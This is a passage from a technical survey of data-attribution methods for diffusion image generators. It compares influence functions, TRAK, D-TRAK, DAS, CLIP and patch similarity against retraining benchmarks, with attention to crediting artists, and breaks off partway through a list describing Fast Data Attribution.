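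The influence function formula requires the model to be at a true minimum of the loss, with positive curvature in every direction. Sindlinger and colleagues point out that neural networks usually violate both conditions. The standard fixes also move the estimate away from the leave-one-out effect. Mlodozeniec and colleagues found that influence functions for diffusion models predict that removing some groups of images will lower the loss on a generated image, but removing them mostly raises it. Including the curvature has a stronger theoretical basis than leaving it out, but it doesn't make the estimate reliable.

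The influence formula also lets the user choose which quantity to explain, whereas the cosine between two images is the same whatever the choice. The first gradient in the formula, $\hat g$, can be the gradient of any smooth quantity that depends on the parameters. For a copyright dispute, Mlodozeniec and colleagues consider the probability of generating the picture the most natural choice. That probability is hard to compute and harder to differentiate, so they use the diffusion loss or other proxies instead. In principle, $\hat g$ could also be the gradient of an aesthetic score.

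### The length of a gradient

The cosine also discards the lengths of both gradients. Dividing by the length of the generated picture's gradient doesn't change the ranking for that picture, because every training image's score is divided by the same number. It does matter when a program averages scores over many pictures, because each picture then gets equal weight. Dividing by the length of the training image's gradient can change the ranking even for a single picture. If two training gradients point the same way and one is ten times as long, a step on the image with the longer gradient changes the loss ten times as much, yet the cosines are equal.

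There is a good reason to ignore gradient length. In *RelatIF*, Barshan, Brunet and Dziugaite (2020) observed that ordinary influence functions keep returning the same outliers and mislabelled examples, which have long gradients and move the whole model, whatever prediction the functions are meant to explain. For a classifier of small photographs, they collected the five most influential training images for each of 10,000 test images. These lists had 50,000 entries but contained only 4,869 different images, and the model gave those images' labels an average probability of 0.511. Relative influence instead divides each image's influence by its general effect on the model. With this measure, the lists contained 26,430 different images, with an average probability of 0.928.

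Relative influence comes in two versions:

$$\frac{\hat g^{\top}H^{-1}g_j}{\|H^{-1}g_j\|}\qquad\text{and}\qquad\frac{\hat g^{\top}H^{-1}g_j}{\sqrt{g_j^{\top}H^{-1}g_j}}.$$

The first version measures influence per unit of movement in the parameters, and ranks images by a cosine taken after the curvature correction. The second measures influence per unit of change in the model's losses on the training data. Its derivation replaces the Hessian $H$ with the closely related Fisher information. For images A and B above, the first version gives 1.000 and 0.997, which puts A slightly ahead. The second gives 0.32 and 3.15, which puts B ahead by a factor of about ten. A ranking by "influence relative to the overall effect" therefore depends on how one measures the overall effect.

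Barshan and colleagues designed relative influence to give people convincing explanations, which limits its use for attribution. They took 100 test images of handwritten digits, removed the top-ranked training image for each, and retrained a simple classifier. Removing the images that ordinary influence ranked first moved the parameters by 0.039 on average and changed the losses on the training set by 0.879 (a root mean square). For relative influence, both changes were about a tenth as large, as intended. But someone asking which contributors affect the quality of the whole model needs to find the broad effects that relative influence divides out.

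In diffusion models, part of a gradient's length is unrelated to the image. Xie and colleagues found that gradients tend to be longer at noisier steps, and training picks the steps at random. They took 500 paintings that their version of TracIn had scored near zero and recomputed each score at the noise level that gave that painting its longest gradient. The paintings rose by an average of 4,287 places in a ranking of 10,000. They correct for this by rescaling the gradients. Taking a cosine at the end, as gradient similarity does, corrects less, because the program has already averaged the loss over noise levels and the levels with long gradients dominate the average's direction.

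Theorists also disagree on which direction the correction should go. *A Bayesian Information-Theoretic Approach to Data Attribution* (2026) scores training examples by how much information the model would lose without them. Its criterion gives more weight to examples with high variance, whereas the cosine form of influence gives them less.

### TRAK and D-TRAK

The small-photograph model has 35.7 million parameters, so its Hessian has about $1.3\times10^{15}$ entries. Nobody inverts a matrix that large, and practical methods differ mainly in what they use in place of the exact inverse.

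TRAK, the method that Park and colleagues introduced along with the LDS, first replaces the network with a linear approximation around its final parameters. In this approximation, each image's gradient plays the role that its pixels would play in an ordinary regression. A random projection then shortens the gradients to $k$ numbers each. If $\phi(x)$ is the projected gradient of image $x$ and $\Phi$ is the matrix with one row for each training image, the score for a diffusion model comes down to

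$$\tau_j=\phi(\hat x)^{\top}(\Phi^{\top}\Phi)^{-1}\phi(x_j).$$

The matrix $\Phi^{\top}\Phi$ replaces the Hessian. A direction counts as steep if many training images have large gradients along it, and with 4,096 numbers per image the matrix has only 16.8 million entries. Without the inverse of this matrix, the score is the dot product of projected gradients. For classifiers, TRAK also multiplies each score by one minus the probability the model assigns to the correct class, so images the model already classifies confidently count for less. The full method averages over several models trained on random subsets and sets small scores to zero.

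Mlodozeniec and colleagues show that the substitute for the Hessian is exact only if the exponential of the negative loss is linear in the parameters, which is an odd condition for a squared error. Their own version requires only that the network's output be linear in the parameters. Because the full matrix is so large, they approximate each layer's part separately with a product of two smaller matrices. *Distilling Diffusion Score Discrepancy for Efficient Training Data Attribution* uses the same kind of layer-by-layer curvature and calls the result a "preconditioned gradient similarity", meaning one that includes the curvature that plain gradient similarity omits.

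D-TRAK fits the theory less comfortably. Zheng and colleagues kept TRAK's formula but took the gradient of something the model was never trained to minimize, the squared size of its predicted noise:

$$\text{TRAK: }\;\mathbb{E}\big[2(\epsilon_\theta-\epsilon)^{\top}\nabla_\theta\epsilon_\theta\big]\qquad\qquad\text{D-TRAK: }\;\mathbb{E}\big[2\,\epsilon_\theta^{\top}\nabla_\theta\epsilon_\theta\big].$$

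They call the change theoretically unjustified, but it predicted the results of retraining better than TRAK did. They then tested a range of mixtures, from weighting by the predicted noise alone to weighting by the true noise alone. TRAK weights by the difference between the two, which puts it in the middle of the range. It scored worst, and scores improved towards both ends.

Zheng and colleagues suggest that the alternative losses preserve more of the information in $\nabla_\theta\epsilon_\theta$, but offer no full explanation. One plausible reading draws on Charpiat and colleagues' objection to loss gradients, that the error remaining by the end of training is mostly noise. A good model's prediction is close to the true noise, so the two ends of the range use large vectors that are nearly equal apart from their sign. TRAK and gradient similarity instead use the small, erratic difference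 between the prediction and the true noise.

| Method | Gradient used for the training image | Curvature correction | Length of the training gradient |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient similarity | Training loss, final model | None | Divided out |
| TracIn | Training loss, several checkpoints | None | Kept |
| Influence function | Training loss, final model | Inverse Hessian | Kept |
| Relative influence | Training loss, final model | Inverse Hessian | Divided out after the correction |
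| TRAK | Training loss, projected | Inverse of $\Phi^{\top}\Phi$ | Kept |
| D-TRAK | Squared size of the predicted noise, projected | Inverse of $\Phi^{\top}\Phi$ | Kept |

### Two copies of the same image

Curvature describes how the rest of the data holds the parameters in place, which is a mild form of redundancy. Exact duplicates are the extreme form. Suppose the training set contains two identical images, and the model can produce a certain picture if it trains on at least one of them. Call the ability to produce the picture 1 and its absence 0. If scores add up, as most methods assume, each method makes two predictions:

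| Method | Score of each copy | Predicted effect of removing one | Predicted effect of removing both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Similarity (cosine, read as an effect) | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Leave-one-out | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Shapley value | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 |
| What actually happens | | 0 | 1 |

Similarity gives the wrong value both for removing one copy and for removing both. Leave-one-out is wrong only for removing both, and the Shapley value only for removing one. No pair of fixed scores can be right in both cases. If removing either copy alone has no effect, both scores must be 0, so they add up to 0 even though removing both copies does have an effect. With ten copies, each would still have a similarity of 1 and a leave-one-out value of 0, but its Shapley value would fall to 0.1. A payment scheme that adds up similarities would pay for the picture ten times.

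An artist's leave-one-out value also depends on who supplied the copies. If one artist supplied both, the model can't generate the picture without that artist's work, so the artist's value is 1. If two artists supplied one each, removing either artist still leaves a copy, so each has a value of 0, even though the cosine similarities are the same in both cases.

An influence function that estimated leave-one-out perfectly would also give duplicated images a score of zero. TRAK avoids some of this problem because Park and colleagues average over models trained on random subsets, partly to deal with duplicates. If each subset contains half the data, a subset with one copy lacks the other about half the time, and in models trained on those subsets the copy matters. Zheng and colleagues, however, mostly run TRAK and D-TRAK on a single model trained on all the data, which takes less compute but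 loses this protection.

Exact duplicates are an extreme case, but near-substitutes are common in large collections. Mlodozeniec and colleagues found that in such collections, the probability of a generated image barely depends on which half of the data is missing. Sindlinger and colleagues write that researchers increasingly doubt leave-one-out as a target, partly because it ignores group effects.

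### What CLIP embeddings leave out

CLIP similarity leaves out the curvature and the gradients, so it contains no information about the model beyond the image it generated. Suppose a small generator and a huge one are trained on the same paintings, and the huge one memorises some of them. If both produce the same picture, each painting gets the same CLIP score for both, even if one generator copied a single painting and the other combined hundreds. In *Nonparametric Data Attribution for Diffusion Models*, Zhao, Du and colleagues (2025) argue that feature-based scores perform poorly because they ignore how the generator behaves.

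Using embeddings from the model under study does not necessarily solve the problem. In 2023, Park and colleagues tested a score based on similarity between internal representations on classifiers. They found that the scores could not meaningfully predict what retraining would do, although they describe the matches from such methods as often compelling to look at.

Researchers also dispute whether CLIP's embeddings are a good measure of similarity between images, since training only compared images with captions. *Cross the Gap* (2025) argues that they are not. Its simplest test uses photographs of dogs and cats. It discards every photograph that CLIP matches to the wrong caption, so all the remaining dogs are closer to "a photo of a dog" than to "a photo of a cat". It then takes each dog in turn and ranks all the other photographs by similarity to it. Some cats still score higher than some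 dogs, which shows that good matches between images and captions don't guarantee good matches between images.

Herzog and Wang (2026), in *Reevaluating the Intra-Modal Misalignment Hypothesis in CLIP*, ran a similar test on encoders from the DINO family, which learn from images without captions. These did worse than CLIP, though they should have done better if captions were to blame. On a 100-point scale of how consistently the right animal came first, searching with an image scored 87.1 for CLIP, 81.8 for DINOv2 and 84.3 for the newer DINOv3. Searching with a caption in CLIP scored 99.3. Herzog and Wang conclude that images are ambiguous queries. A dog on a sofa resembles both other dogs and a cat on a sofa, and the query doesn't indicate which resemblance counts. CLIP's image embeddings do contain the distinction, since 16 labelled photographs of each animal were enough to classify 99.7%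 correctly from the embeddings.

They also answer a theoretical argument. Critics had reasoned that two images can be equally close to the caption "cat" and still lie anywhere relative to each other, so training leaves their similarity undetermined. Herzog and Wang reply that this holds for one caption but not for thousands. If the embeddings have $d$ numbers, an image's similarities to $d$ independent captions determine its embedding completely, and so determine its similarity to every other image. (They acknowledge that the captions' embeddings also move during training, so they are not really fixed points.)

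This reply shows that CLIP's image similarities are not arbitrary, but it also implies that two images equally close to every caption must have the same embedding. A difference in brushwork can therefore affect the cosine only if it changes how well some text fits the image. A painter whose contribution lies mainly in brushwork may get a score that mostly reflects the subjects of the paintings.

Ordinary cosine similarity mixes objects and style in proportions that nobody chose. Herzog and Wang improve image searches by keeping only the directions of the embedding that best separate the names of objects, which discards much of the background and style. Somebody attributing paintings might instead keep the directions that describe style. The two choices could easily lead to crediting different artists for the same picture.

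### The optimal denoiser

Theory also supplies an argument in favour of similarity, and it comes from the diffusion loss itself. Suppose a network could minimize that loss perfectly on a finite training set. Given a noisy picture $x_t$, its best guess at the clean picture would be a weighted average of the training images $z_j$, with weights

$$W_j=\frac{\exp\!\big(-\|x_t-\sqrt{\bar\alpha_t}\,z_j\|^2/2(1-\bar\alpha_t)\big)}{\sum_i\exp\!\big(-\|x_t-\sqrt{\bar\alpha_t}\,z_i\|^2/2(1-\bar\alpha_t)\big)}.$$

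$W_j$ is the probability that the noisy picture started out as training image $j$, and it depends only on the distances from that picture to the training images. For this ideal denoiser, closer images contribute more. The weights sum to 1, so a larger weight for one image leaves less for the others. If the squared distances to two training images are 2 and 4 and the noise variance $1-\bar\alpha_t$ is 0.5, the nearer image gets 88% of the weight, and with a variance of 0.1 it gets 99.995%. Two identical training images would split their weight equally, as they split the Shapley value, but each would get a full cosine similarity of 1 with a generated copy.

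*An analytic theory of creativity in convolutional diffusion models* (Kamb and Ganguli, 2024) explains why the ideal denoiser is useless for generating new pictures. When a picture drifts slightly towards one training image, the denoiser gives that image more weight, which pulls the picture closer still, until it matches the training image exactly. Real networks can produce new pictures only because they fall short of this ideal.

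Kamb and Ganguli trace the shortfall to two properties of convolutional networks, which process an image through small sliding windows. Each output pixel depends only on a nearby patch of the input, and the network processes a patch the same way wherever it appears. They work out the best denoiser with both properties. It has the same form as before, but the weights now apply to patches, so the output is a mosaic in which one corner can draw on a patch of one training image and the next corner on a patch of another. With one setting calibrated to the network, the formula predicted the outputs of trained convolutional models picture by picture, with a median $r^2$ (the share of the variation it accounts for) of 0.94 to 0.96 on four small datasets. *Information Spreading in Diffusion Models from Effective Field Theory* (2026), which builds on the formula, also describes close sample-by-sample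 agreement with real models.

Zhao and colleagues turn the patch weights into an attribution score. They add noise to a generated image at five levels and compare the patch around every pixel with all the patches in the training set. The patches are 3 to 21 pixels wide and generally larger at higher noise levels. For each position, they add up the weights of the 100 best-matching patches from each training image, then sum over positions and average over noise levels. They also compare downscaled copies of the patches to capture coarser structure. The method predicts the results of retraining considerably better than CLIP similarity does, and like CLIP similarity, it needs no access to the generator.

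The formula compares patches by their pixels, so it does not support using CLIP similarity or the cosine of two gradients. It is also less accurate for networks with attention, which lets distant parts of a picture affect one another. For such models, Kamb and Ganguli's median $r^2$ on one of the datasets fell to about 0.77. Stable Diffusion uses attention and also responds to text, which the formula does not include. A weight measures how much a patch contributed when it was in the training data. If an equally close patch from another painting could replace it, removing the first patch would change nothing.

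Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that their method gives the same answer for every model trained on the same data. They report that this matters less than one might expect, because the scores held up across several architectures and training set-ups. They also defend a broader idea of attribution, since people can often recognise which images inspired a picture without knowing how it was made. That judgement rests on "perceived similarity" rather than "parametric causality". Perceived similarity is a coherent thing to measure, and many artists who complain about generators may have it in mind.

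## Single generated images tested by retraining

In 2023 Zheng and colleagues built a benchmark that compares attribution scores for single generated images with the results of retraining. At least three later groups have used it, and it covers five sets of training images. CIFAR-10 is a standard collection of 50,000 photographs in ten classes, at 32 by 32 pixels, and CIFAR-2 is a sample of 5,000 of its cars and horses. CelebA has 5,000 celebrity faces at 64 by 64 pixels. ArtBench-2 has 5,000 artworks in two styles, Post-Impressionism and Japanese ukiyo-e, and ArtBench-5 has 12,500 in five styles, both at 256 by 256 pixels.

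The models are small by current standards. Zheng and colleagues train the photograph models from scratch, with 36 million parameters for CIFAR and 119 million for the faces. For the artworks, they fine-tune Stable Diffusion through an add-on with 25.5 million parameters.

For each training set, they draw 64 random halves and train three models on each half, for a total of 192 models. They then measure each model's diffusion loss on 1,000 generated images and on 1,000 real images held out from all training. The held-out images are a useful check, but disputes about credit concern the generated ones.

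*Diffusion Attribution Score* (Lin, Tao and colleagues, 2024) added a method called DAS to the benchmark. (This is not the same group as the Lin and colleagues who studied the 258 painters.) DAS corrects for curvature much as TRAK does, but it estimates how far the model's predicted noise would shift if a training image were removed from the training set, whereas TRAK estimates the change in the loss. The table gives the average LDS in percent, first for held-out images and then for generated ones. All the gradient-based methods use 100 noise levels.

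| Method | CIFAR-2 | CIFAR-10 | CelebA | ArtBench-2 | ArtBench-5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pixel cosine | 7.9 / 5.4 | 2.7 / 2.6 | 6.2 / −4.4 | 2.6 / 2.7 | 2.0 / 3.2 |
| CLIP cosine | 8.5 / 4.0 | 3.4 / 1.7 | 10.9 / 3.0 | 8.6 / 8.7 | 6.6 / 6.6 |
| Gradient cosine | 4.9 / 3.9 | 0.6 / 1.8 | 4.8 / 4.4 | 16.0 / 10.7 | 9.9 / 8.2 |
| TRAK | 23.6 / 15.9 | 13.6 / 10.3 | 20.0 / 14.7 | 27.3 / 20.0 | 21.0 / 19.5 |
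| D-TRAK | 33.7 / 25.7 | 20.6 / 16.1 | 28.7 / 21.5 | 32.4 / 26.5 | 27.5 / 23.9 |
| DAS | 43.1 / 30.7 | 33.2 / 23.7 | 33.8 / 30.7 | 40.8 / 32.3 | 37.7 / 32.8 |

### How low the similarity scores are

An LDS of 4% is close to guessing. If the sums of scores and the losses are roughly normally distributed, a method with that LDS orders two random subsets correctly about 51% of the time. D-TRAK's LDS of 25.7% corresponds to about 59%, and DAS, the best method here, has an LDS of 30.7%, which corresponds to about 60%.

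These are also averages over 1,000 pictures. With only 64 subsets, the correlation between two unrelated orderings of them varies by chance with a standard deviation of about 13 percentage points. The averages show that CLIP similarity carries some information about what retraining does, but not that the list of training images for any particular picture is right.

However, getting that information in other ways takes a lot of computation. Zheng and colleagues also tried a direct method, training models on random halves of the data and scoring each training image by the difference in average loss between the models that had it and those that didn't. With 64 models, this gave an LDS of 4.1% on generated CIFAR-2 pictures, about the same as CLIP similarity, which needs no retraining. On ArtBench-2, it took 128 models to match CLIP's 8.7%. The direct method does badly because it has to estimate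 5,000 scores from a few hundred noisy losses. With 512 models, it reached only 13.0% on CIFAR-2, though it was still improving.

Which similarity score does best depends on the images, so a test on one dataset may not identify the best score for another. On held-out photographs, CLIP beats gradient similarity on all three sets. On held-out artworks, gradient similarity beats CLIP, and on ArtBench-2 it scores nearly twice as high. Pixel similarity beats CLIP on generated pictures from both CIFAR sets but does much worse than CLIP on the artworks.

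The results are oddest for faces, where pixel similarity has an LDS of 6.2% on held-out images and −4.4% on generated ones, with an uncertainty of about 1.6 points on the second figure. The negative score means that models trained on the images with more similar pixels tended to fit the generated face slightly worse. (A later table by Zhao and colleagues reprints the figures for generated faces without their minus signs, so the method appears to work.) The LDS of CLIP similarity stays positive but falls by more than two thirds from held-out to generated faces.

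Nobody has fully explained why generated pictures are harder to attribute. Lin, Tao and colleagues, who see the same drop for DAS, suggest that the quality of the generated pictures may matter, but leave the question open. Another possibility is that a model fits its own output well whichever half of the data it trained on. The losses would then differ less between subsets, and their order would depend more on chance.

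Larger training sets also tend to lower the scores. CLIP similarity loses more than half its LDS on generated pictures between CIFAR-2 and CIFAR-10, and about a quarter between ArtBench-2 and ArtBench-5. DAS loses less, about a quarter on the photographs and nothing on the artworks. Zheng and colleagues expected a drop because a larger set has more images to tell apart. The drop also fits what Mlodozeniec and colleagues found about near-substitutes in large collections. The benchmark's largest training set has 50,000 images, while a commercial generator may train on billions. CLIP's LDS might keep falling towards zero at that scale, though this is a guess, and these figures give no reason to expect it to rise.

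### What the curvature correction adds

Gradient similarity and TRAK start from the same projected gradients, so comparing them nearly isolates the effect of TRAK's curvature correction. On generated CIFAR-2 images, the plain dot product of the gradients has an LDS of 4.0%, and TRAK has 15.9%. The figures are 1.9% and 10.3% on CIFAR-10, and 10.2% and 20.0% on ArtBench-2.

Gradient length matters very little here. On CIFAR-2, replacing the dot product with the cosine changes the LDS from 4.0% to 3.9%. Relative influence, which divides out the length after the curvature correction, scores 15.9%, the same as TRAK. Averaging the dot products from four saved checkpoints, as TracInCP does, gives 3.7%. On ArtBench-2, this averaging raises the LDS from 10.2% to 13.9%, still well below TRAK.

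Some of TRAK's lead comes from tuning. TRAK and D-TRAK both add a damping constant to the curvature matrix. Zheng and colleagues tried values from 0.01 to 5 million on the benchmark and reported the best result. Enough damping turns TRAK back into a plain dot product, so a version tuned this way could hardly have scored below gradient similarity. The similarity scores have no damping constant. Someone attributing a real picture wouldn't have the answers to tune on, though Zheng and colleagues suggest using a smaller benchmark or checking the top matches by eye.

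The correction also needs accurate gradients. With 10 noise levels instead of 100, TRAK's LDS on generated CIFAR-2 pictures falls to 5.8%, barely above the 5.4% for raw pixels. On CIFAR-10 it falls to 2.2%, which is below raw pixels. Presumably inverting the matrix amplifies the noise in the gradients, and 10 levels leave too much of it. D-TRAK does far better with 10 levels, outscoring even TRAK with 100 on all five datasets.

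### Patches and better encoders

The patch method of Zhao and colleagues is the best argument that attribution doesn't require the model's gradients, because it needs no access to the generator. The table shows its LDS on generated images.

| Method | Uses the generator's gradients? | CIFAR-2 | CIFAR-10 | CelebA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP cosine | No | 4.0 | 1.7 | 3.0 |
| Patch similarity | No | 15.9 | 7.4 | 13.9 |
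| TRAK, 100 noise levels | Yes | 15.9 | 10.3 | 14.7 |
| D-TRAK, 10 noise levels | Yes | 18.8 | 11.1 | 16.8 |
| D-TRAK, 100 noise levels | Yes | 25.7 | 16.1 | 21.5 |

Patch similarity's score is about four times CLIP's, and it roughly ties with TRAK's on two of the three sets. Zhao and colleagues chose the patch sizes and other settings by LDS on held-out images, then kept them fixed for the generated images, which is fairer than tuning them on the final test.

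Zhao and colleagues compared their method only with the 10-level versions of TRAK and D-TRAK. Their 2025 preprint says the method closely matches gradient-based approaches. That is true of D-TRAK with 10 levels, but not of D-TRAK with 100, let alone DAS. The abstract of the 2026 conference version claims only that the method is the best of those tested that use neither parameters nor gradients. In a summary for lay readers, they add that the scores are estimates of influence and don't prove that a model used the data. They tested only models trained from scratch on photographs, so the evidence doesn't extend to Stable Diffusion.

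Aivalis, Klampanos and colleagues (2026), in *FrED*, get a similar result for Stable Diffusion by a different method. They still compare embeddings but replace the usual CLIP encoder. Of the several encoders they tested, ViT-g-14 gave the best LDS. It is a large network trained on the two billion image-caption pairs in LAION-2B. They credit the size and variety of that collection, which they think let the encoder pick up finer differences of style. Since ViT-g-14 is a bigger relative of CLIP and also learned from captions, its success doesn't suggest that learning from captions was the problem.

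Their full method, FrED, reaches 21.3% on generated ArtBench-2 pictures and 18.4% on ArtBench-5. On the same pictures, CLIP cosine gets about 9% and 7%, and TRAK gets 20.0% and 19.5%. FrED's results can't be credited to the encoder alone, because the method also favours training images that are unusual within the collection and boosts those that rank high in a database of artists, genres, teachers and influences. Aivalis and colleagues found that giving the database equal weight with the embeddings added noise, so they use it only to adjust the embedding scores.

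FrED also raises the similarity term to the tenth power, a step Aivalis and colleagues call critical. With this change, a painting with a similarity of 0.9 counts about 58 times as much as one with 0.6, instead of 1.5 times as much. The power doesn't change the order of the similarities, so a list of the nearest paintings would be the same with or without it.

The spacing of CLIP's scores matters because the LDS adds them up. The sum of a picture's cosines with every image in a subset depends only on the average direction of the subset's embeddings. Two random halves of 5,000 images have nearly the same average, and a few very close matches hardly change it. If a picture depends on a few training images, thousands of middling scores outweigh theirs in the sum. Part of CLIP's low LDS may therefore come from how its scores are spaced, and its list of top matches could be better than an LDS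 of 4% suggests.

CLIP may be more useful for shortlisting training images than for dividing credit among them. To save computation, Lin, Tao and colleagues used CLIP to pick the 1,000 training images closest to a generated image, calculated DAS for only those, and gave the other 4,000 a score of zero. They report that the shortcut works.

A method that predicts retraining better can also find training images that look more like the generated one. When Zheng and colleagues looked at the top matches, D-TRAK's resembled the generated pictures more than TRAK's did. Zhao and colleagues likewise saw a closer resemblance in the matches from patch similarity than in those from CLIP. Judgements by eye are weak evidence, but in both comparisons the method with the closer-looking matches also had the higher LDS.

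### Removing the top 1,000 images

The removal test uses only the top of the ranking, so the spacing of the scores doesn't affect it. Each group ran it on 60 generated pictures, removing the top 1,000 training images for each. The table shows the median pixel distance between the original picture and the one regenerated after retraining. This distance is larger when the removed images mattered more.

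| Method that chose the images | CIFAR-2 | CelebA | Tested by |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP cosine | 6.7 | 10.3 | Zhao and colleagues |
| D-TRAK | 7.7 | 13.2 | Zhao and colleagues |
| Patch similarity | 8.4 | 14.4 | Zhao and colleagues |
| TRAK | 5.9 | 11.0 | Zheng and colleagues |
| D-TRAK | 9.0 | 15.1 | Zheng and colleagues |
| DAS | 10.6 | | Lin, Tao and colleagues |

In the one test that included CLIP, retraining without the images it ranked highest changed the generated images least. In one CIFAR-2 example, the model still generated a car after retraining without CLIP's top 1,000 training images, as it did after retraining without randomly chosen ones. After retraining without the images that patch similarity or D-TRAK ranked highest, it generated something between a car and a horse.

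The removal test and the LDS sometimes disagree, though. Patch similarity beats D-TRAK here, although it has a lower LDS. CLIP also comes closer to the gradient methods than it does on the LDS. Its distance on CIFAR-2 is 87% of D-TRAK's in the same test, while TRAK's is 66% of D-TRAK's in the test by Zheng and colleagues, even though TRAK's LDS is four times CLIP's. This comparison is rough, since the groups may have used different pictures and different versions of D-TRAK, and D-TRAK's own result differs by more than a point between the two tests. Still, it fits the suspicion that CLIP's top matches are better than one would expect from its LDS.

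For ArtBench-2, Zheng and colleagues measured distance in Stable Diffusion's compressed encoding, so the numbers are on a different scale. TRAK reached a distance of 168 and D-TRAK 188, and DAS later reached 204. None of these studies ran the removal test with CLIP on artworks.

Removing 1,000 images also takes out a fifth of each of these training sets, and about 40% of the cars in CIFAR-2 if all 1,000 are cars. The test can show that a method finds the right region of the training data, but not that the image ranked first matters more than the one ranked 500th. A claim by one artist with 19 paintings depends on such differences.

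### The loss as a stand-in for the picture

All the LDS figures above use the diffusion loss, and Lin, Tao and colleagues doubt that it captures what people care about. Their example is a model trained on cats and dogs that generates a cat. If the model were retrained without any cats and started from the same noise, it would produce a dog. The picture would change completely, but the loss might stay much the same.

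In a test on CIFAR-2, 60 pictures were regenerated after retraining the model without 1,000 random training images. The change in a picture's pixels had a correlation of only 0.26 with the change in its loss, and 0.49 with the difference between the noise predicted by the original and retrained models. So a method could predict the loss perfectly and still be poor at predicting which pictures would change.

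Lin, Tao and colleagues nevertheless score DAS against the loss, to keep the comparison with D-TRAK fair. They justify this by arguing that the change in loss and the change in predicted noise rank the subsets identically. They assume that each retrained model is the best possible denoiser, whose remaining errors are unrelated to anything another model could predict. Their experiment suggests that real networks fall short of this, since two quantities that ranked everything identically would be unlikely to correlate so differently with the pictures.

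Zheng and colleagues found that the choice of target can matter even more. They kept the same retrained models but changed the quantity the scores had to predict. On generated CIFAR-2 pictures, a version of D-TRAK had an LDS of 22.6% when the target was the usual diffusion loss and 18.2% when it was the original, weighted form. When the target was the squared size of the predicted noise, its LDS was only 0.15%, although D-TRAK uses the gradients of that quantity. TRAK's LDS was 0.25%. They suspect that this quantity doesn't behave like a sum of contributions from separate training images, in which case no method that adds up scores could predict it.

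## Models with a known source, and embeddings trained to predict influence

Retraining tests use small models because retraining a large image generator for every ranking is too expensive. Wang, Efros and colleagues (2023) avoided this expense in *Evaluating Data Attribution for Text-to-Image Models* by adding images instead of removing them. They briefly trained Stable Diffusion on one new photograph or a few artworks in one style, then generated pictures of the photographed object or in the same style. The added images, or exemplars, certainly influenced those pictures, so an attribution method should be able to find them.

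### One exemplar among a million images

Each round of extra training takes about six minutes. Wang and colleagues tuned 6,930 models to one object each, using a single ImageNet photograph per model, and 11,362 models to one style each, using about seven images per model on average. They generated more than four million pictures with these models. Some prompts place the object in a new scene, and others change the medium, for instance to a tattoo or a watercolour.

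The test mixes the exemplars with a million random images from LAION-400M, a collection of captioned images from the web. It ranks all the images by similarity to a generated picture and measures the share of exemplars in the top 10. A random ranking would put about one in 100,000 exemplars there. The figures below show this share as a percentage, averaged over four test sets, before and after adding one trained layer to the encoder.

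| Encoder | What it learned from | Objects | Objects, with layer | Styles | Styles, with layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DINO | Images without labels | 55 | 60 | 20 | 23 |
| ViT | Images with class labels | 50 | 57 | 23 | 24 |
| CLIP | Images with captions | 34 | 46 | 20 | 28 |
| SSCD | Copies of images | 33 | 35 | 17 | 17 |
| ALADIN | Groups of images in one style | 19 | 24 | 18 | 23 |

Without the extra layer, DINO finds the right photograph far more often than CLIP. Part of its lead may come from the design, since DINO learned from ImageNet and the object exemplars come from ImageNet, while the million other images don't. SSCD, a copy detector, does no better than CLIP because the generated pictures are new compositions. The specialised style encoder, ALADIN, does slightly worse than CLIP even on styles. (The style figures have a lower ceiling, because an artist with twelve exemplars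 can have at most ten of them in the top 10.)

CLIP also misses many exemplars when the medium changes. On object classes that Wang and colleagues kept out of the layer's training, plain CLIP found 64% of the exemplars when the prompt described a new scene, but only 29% when it named another medium, such as charcoal drawing, although the exemplar was equally a source of both kinds of image.

Wang and colleagues left the encoder unchanged and trained the extra layer as two linear maps, one for training images and one for generated images. Training moves a generated image's embedding towards that of its own exemplar and away from those of other exemplars. It also penalises maps that differ greatly from a rotation. Applying the same rotation to both sets of embeddings would leave every cosine unchanged, so the improvement must come from small departures from rotation and from treating real and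 generated images differently.

CLIP gained the most, and training a layer on objects alone raised its object score further, to 51%. Replacing the linear map with a more flexible two-layer network lowered CLIP's scores to 24% on objects and 7% on styles, because the network overfitted the exemplars it was trained on.

A control experiment suggests that CLIP's gain had little to do with influence. Wang and colleagues generated pictures from captions of the exemplar images, using ordinary Stable Diffusion that had not been tuned on the exemplars, and trained the layer on these pairs. Averaged over objects and styles, CLIP rose from 27.1% to 35.9%, compared with 36.3% for a layer trained on the same amount of data from the tuned models. The control therefore reproduced about 96% of the gain. The layer had mostly learned how generated pictures differ from real ones that fit the same caption.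 For DINO, the control reproduced a little over half of the gain.

### When the source always looks like the result

Tuning a model to one exemplar makes influence and resemblance coincide, because the extra training is meant to reproduce the exemplar's object or style. Wang and colleagues also removed by hand the categories in which the generated images did not match the exemplar faithfully. This makes the benchmark cleaner, but it excludes any training image that affected the model without leaving a visible trace in the generated image, and a similarity score would fail in those cases.

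In ordinary training, a model learns to draw cats from many images, so removing the one that most resembles a new picture may change little. The benchmark can't detect this because it never removes training images. It also counts only the exemplar as correct, although the model learned to draw cats mostly from the original training set. Wang and colleagues acknowledge the original set's influence as noise in their labels.

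They also tried a harder version by tuning Stable Diffusion on up to 1,000 unrelated photographs from MS-COCO, a collection of captioned everyday scenes. Encoders that did well on the benchmark also tended to do well with 10 or 100 photographs, but the relationship was weaker with 1,000. An overlapping group, Wang, Hertzmann and colleagues (2024), later wrote in *Data Attribution for Text-to-Image Models by Unlearning Synthesized Images* that the approach generalises only to a limited extent to large-scale training.

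The same limitation applies to the percentages that the 2023 paper derives from its similarities. A plain softmax over a million cosines gives every image roughly 0.0001%, so Wang and colleagues fitted a temperature and a cut-off that concentrate the total on the exemplars. In one of their examples, the top image then receives 25.6% and the next 5.5%. The fitting assumed that the exemplars deserve all the credit. The percentages reflect how confidently the method picks out an added exemplar, and the benchmark doesn't test them as shares of influence in an ordinary model.

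### Fast Data Attribution

Wang, Hertzmann and colleagues (2025), in *Fast Data Attribution for Text-to-Image Models*, kept the similarity search but trained the embedding on estimates of influence. The estimates come from a slow "teacher" method, attribution by unlearning, which makes the model forget a generated picture and scores each training image by how much the model's loss on it rises. For a model trained on the 118,287 photographs of MS-COCO, the procedure is:

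1. Generate 5,000 pictures from MS-COCO captions.
2. For each picture, use DINO to find the 10,000 most similar training images.
3. Score those images with the teacher and convert the scores to ranks, from 1/10,000 for the most influential to 1 for the least.
4. Combine DINO's embedding of each image with CLIP's embedding of its caption or prompt, and pass the result through a small three-layer network.
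5. Train the network until the cosine between two of its outputs predicts the teacher's rank.
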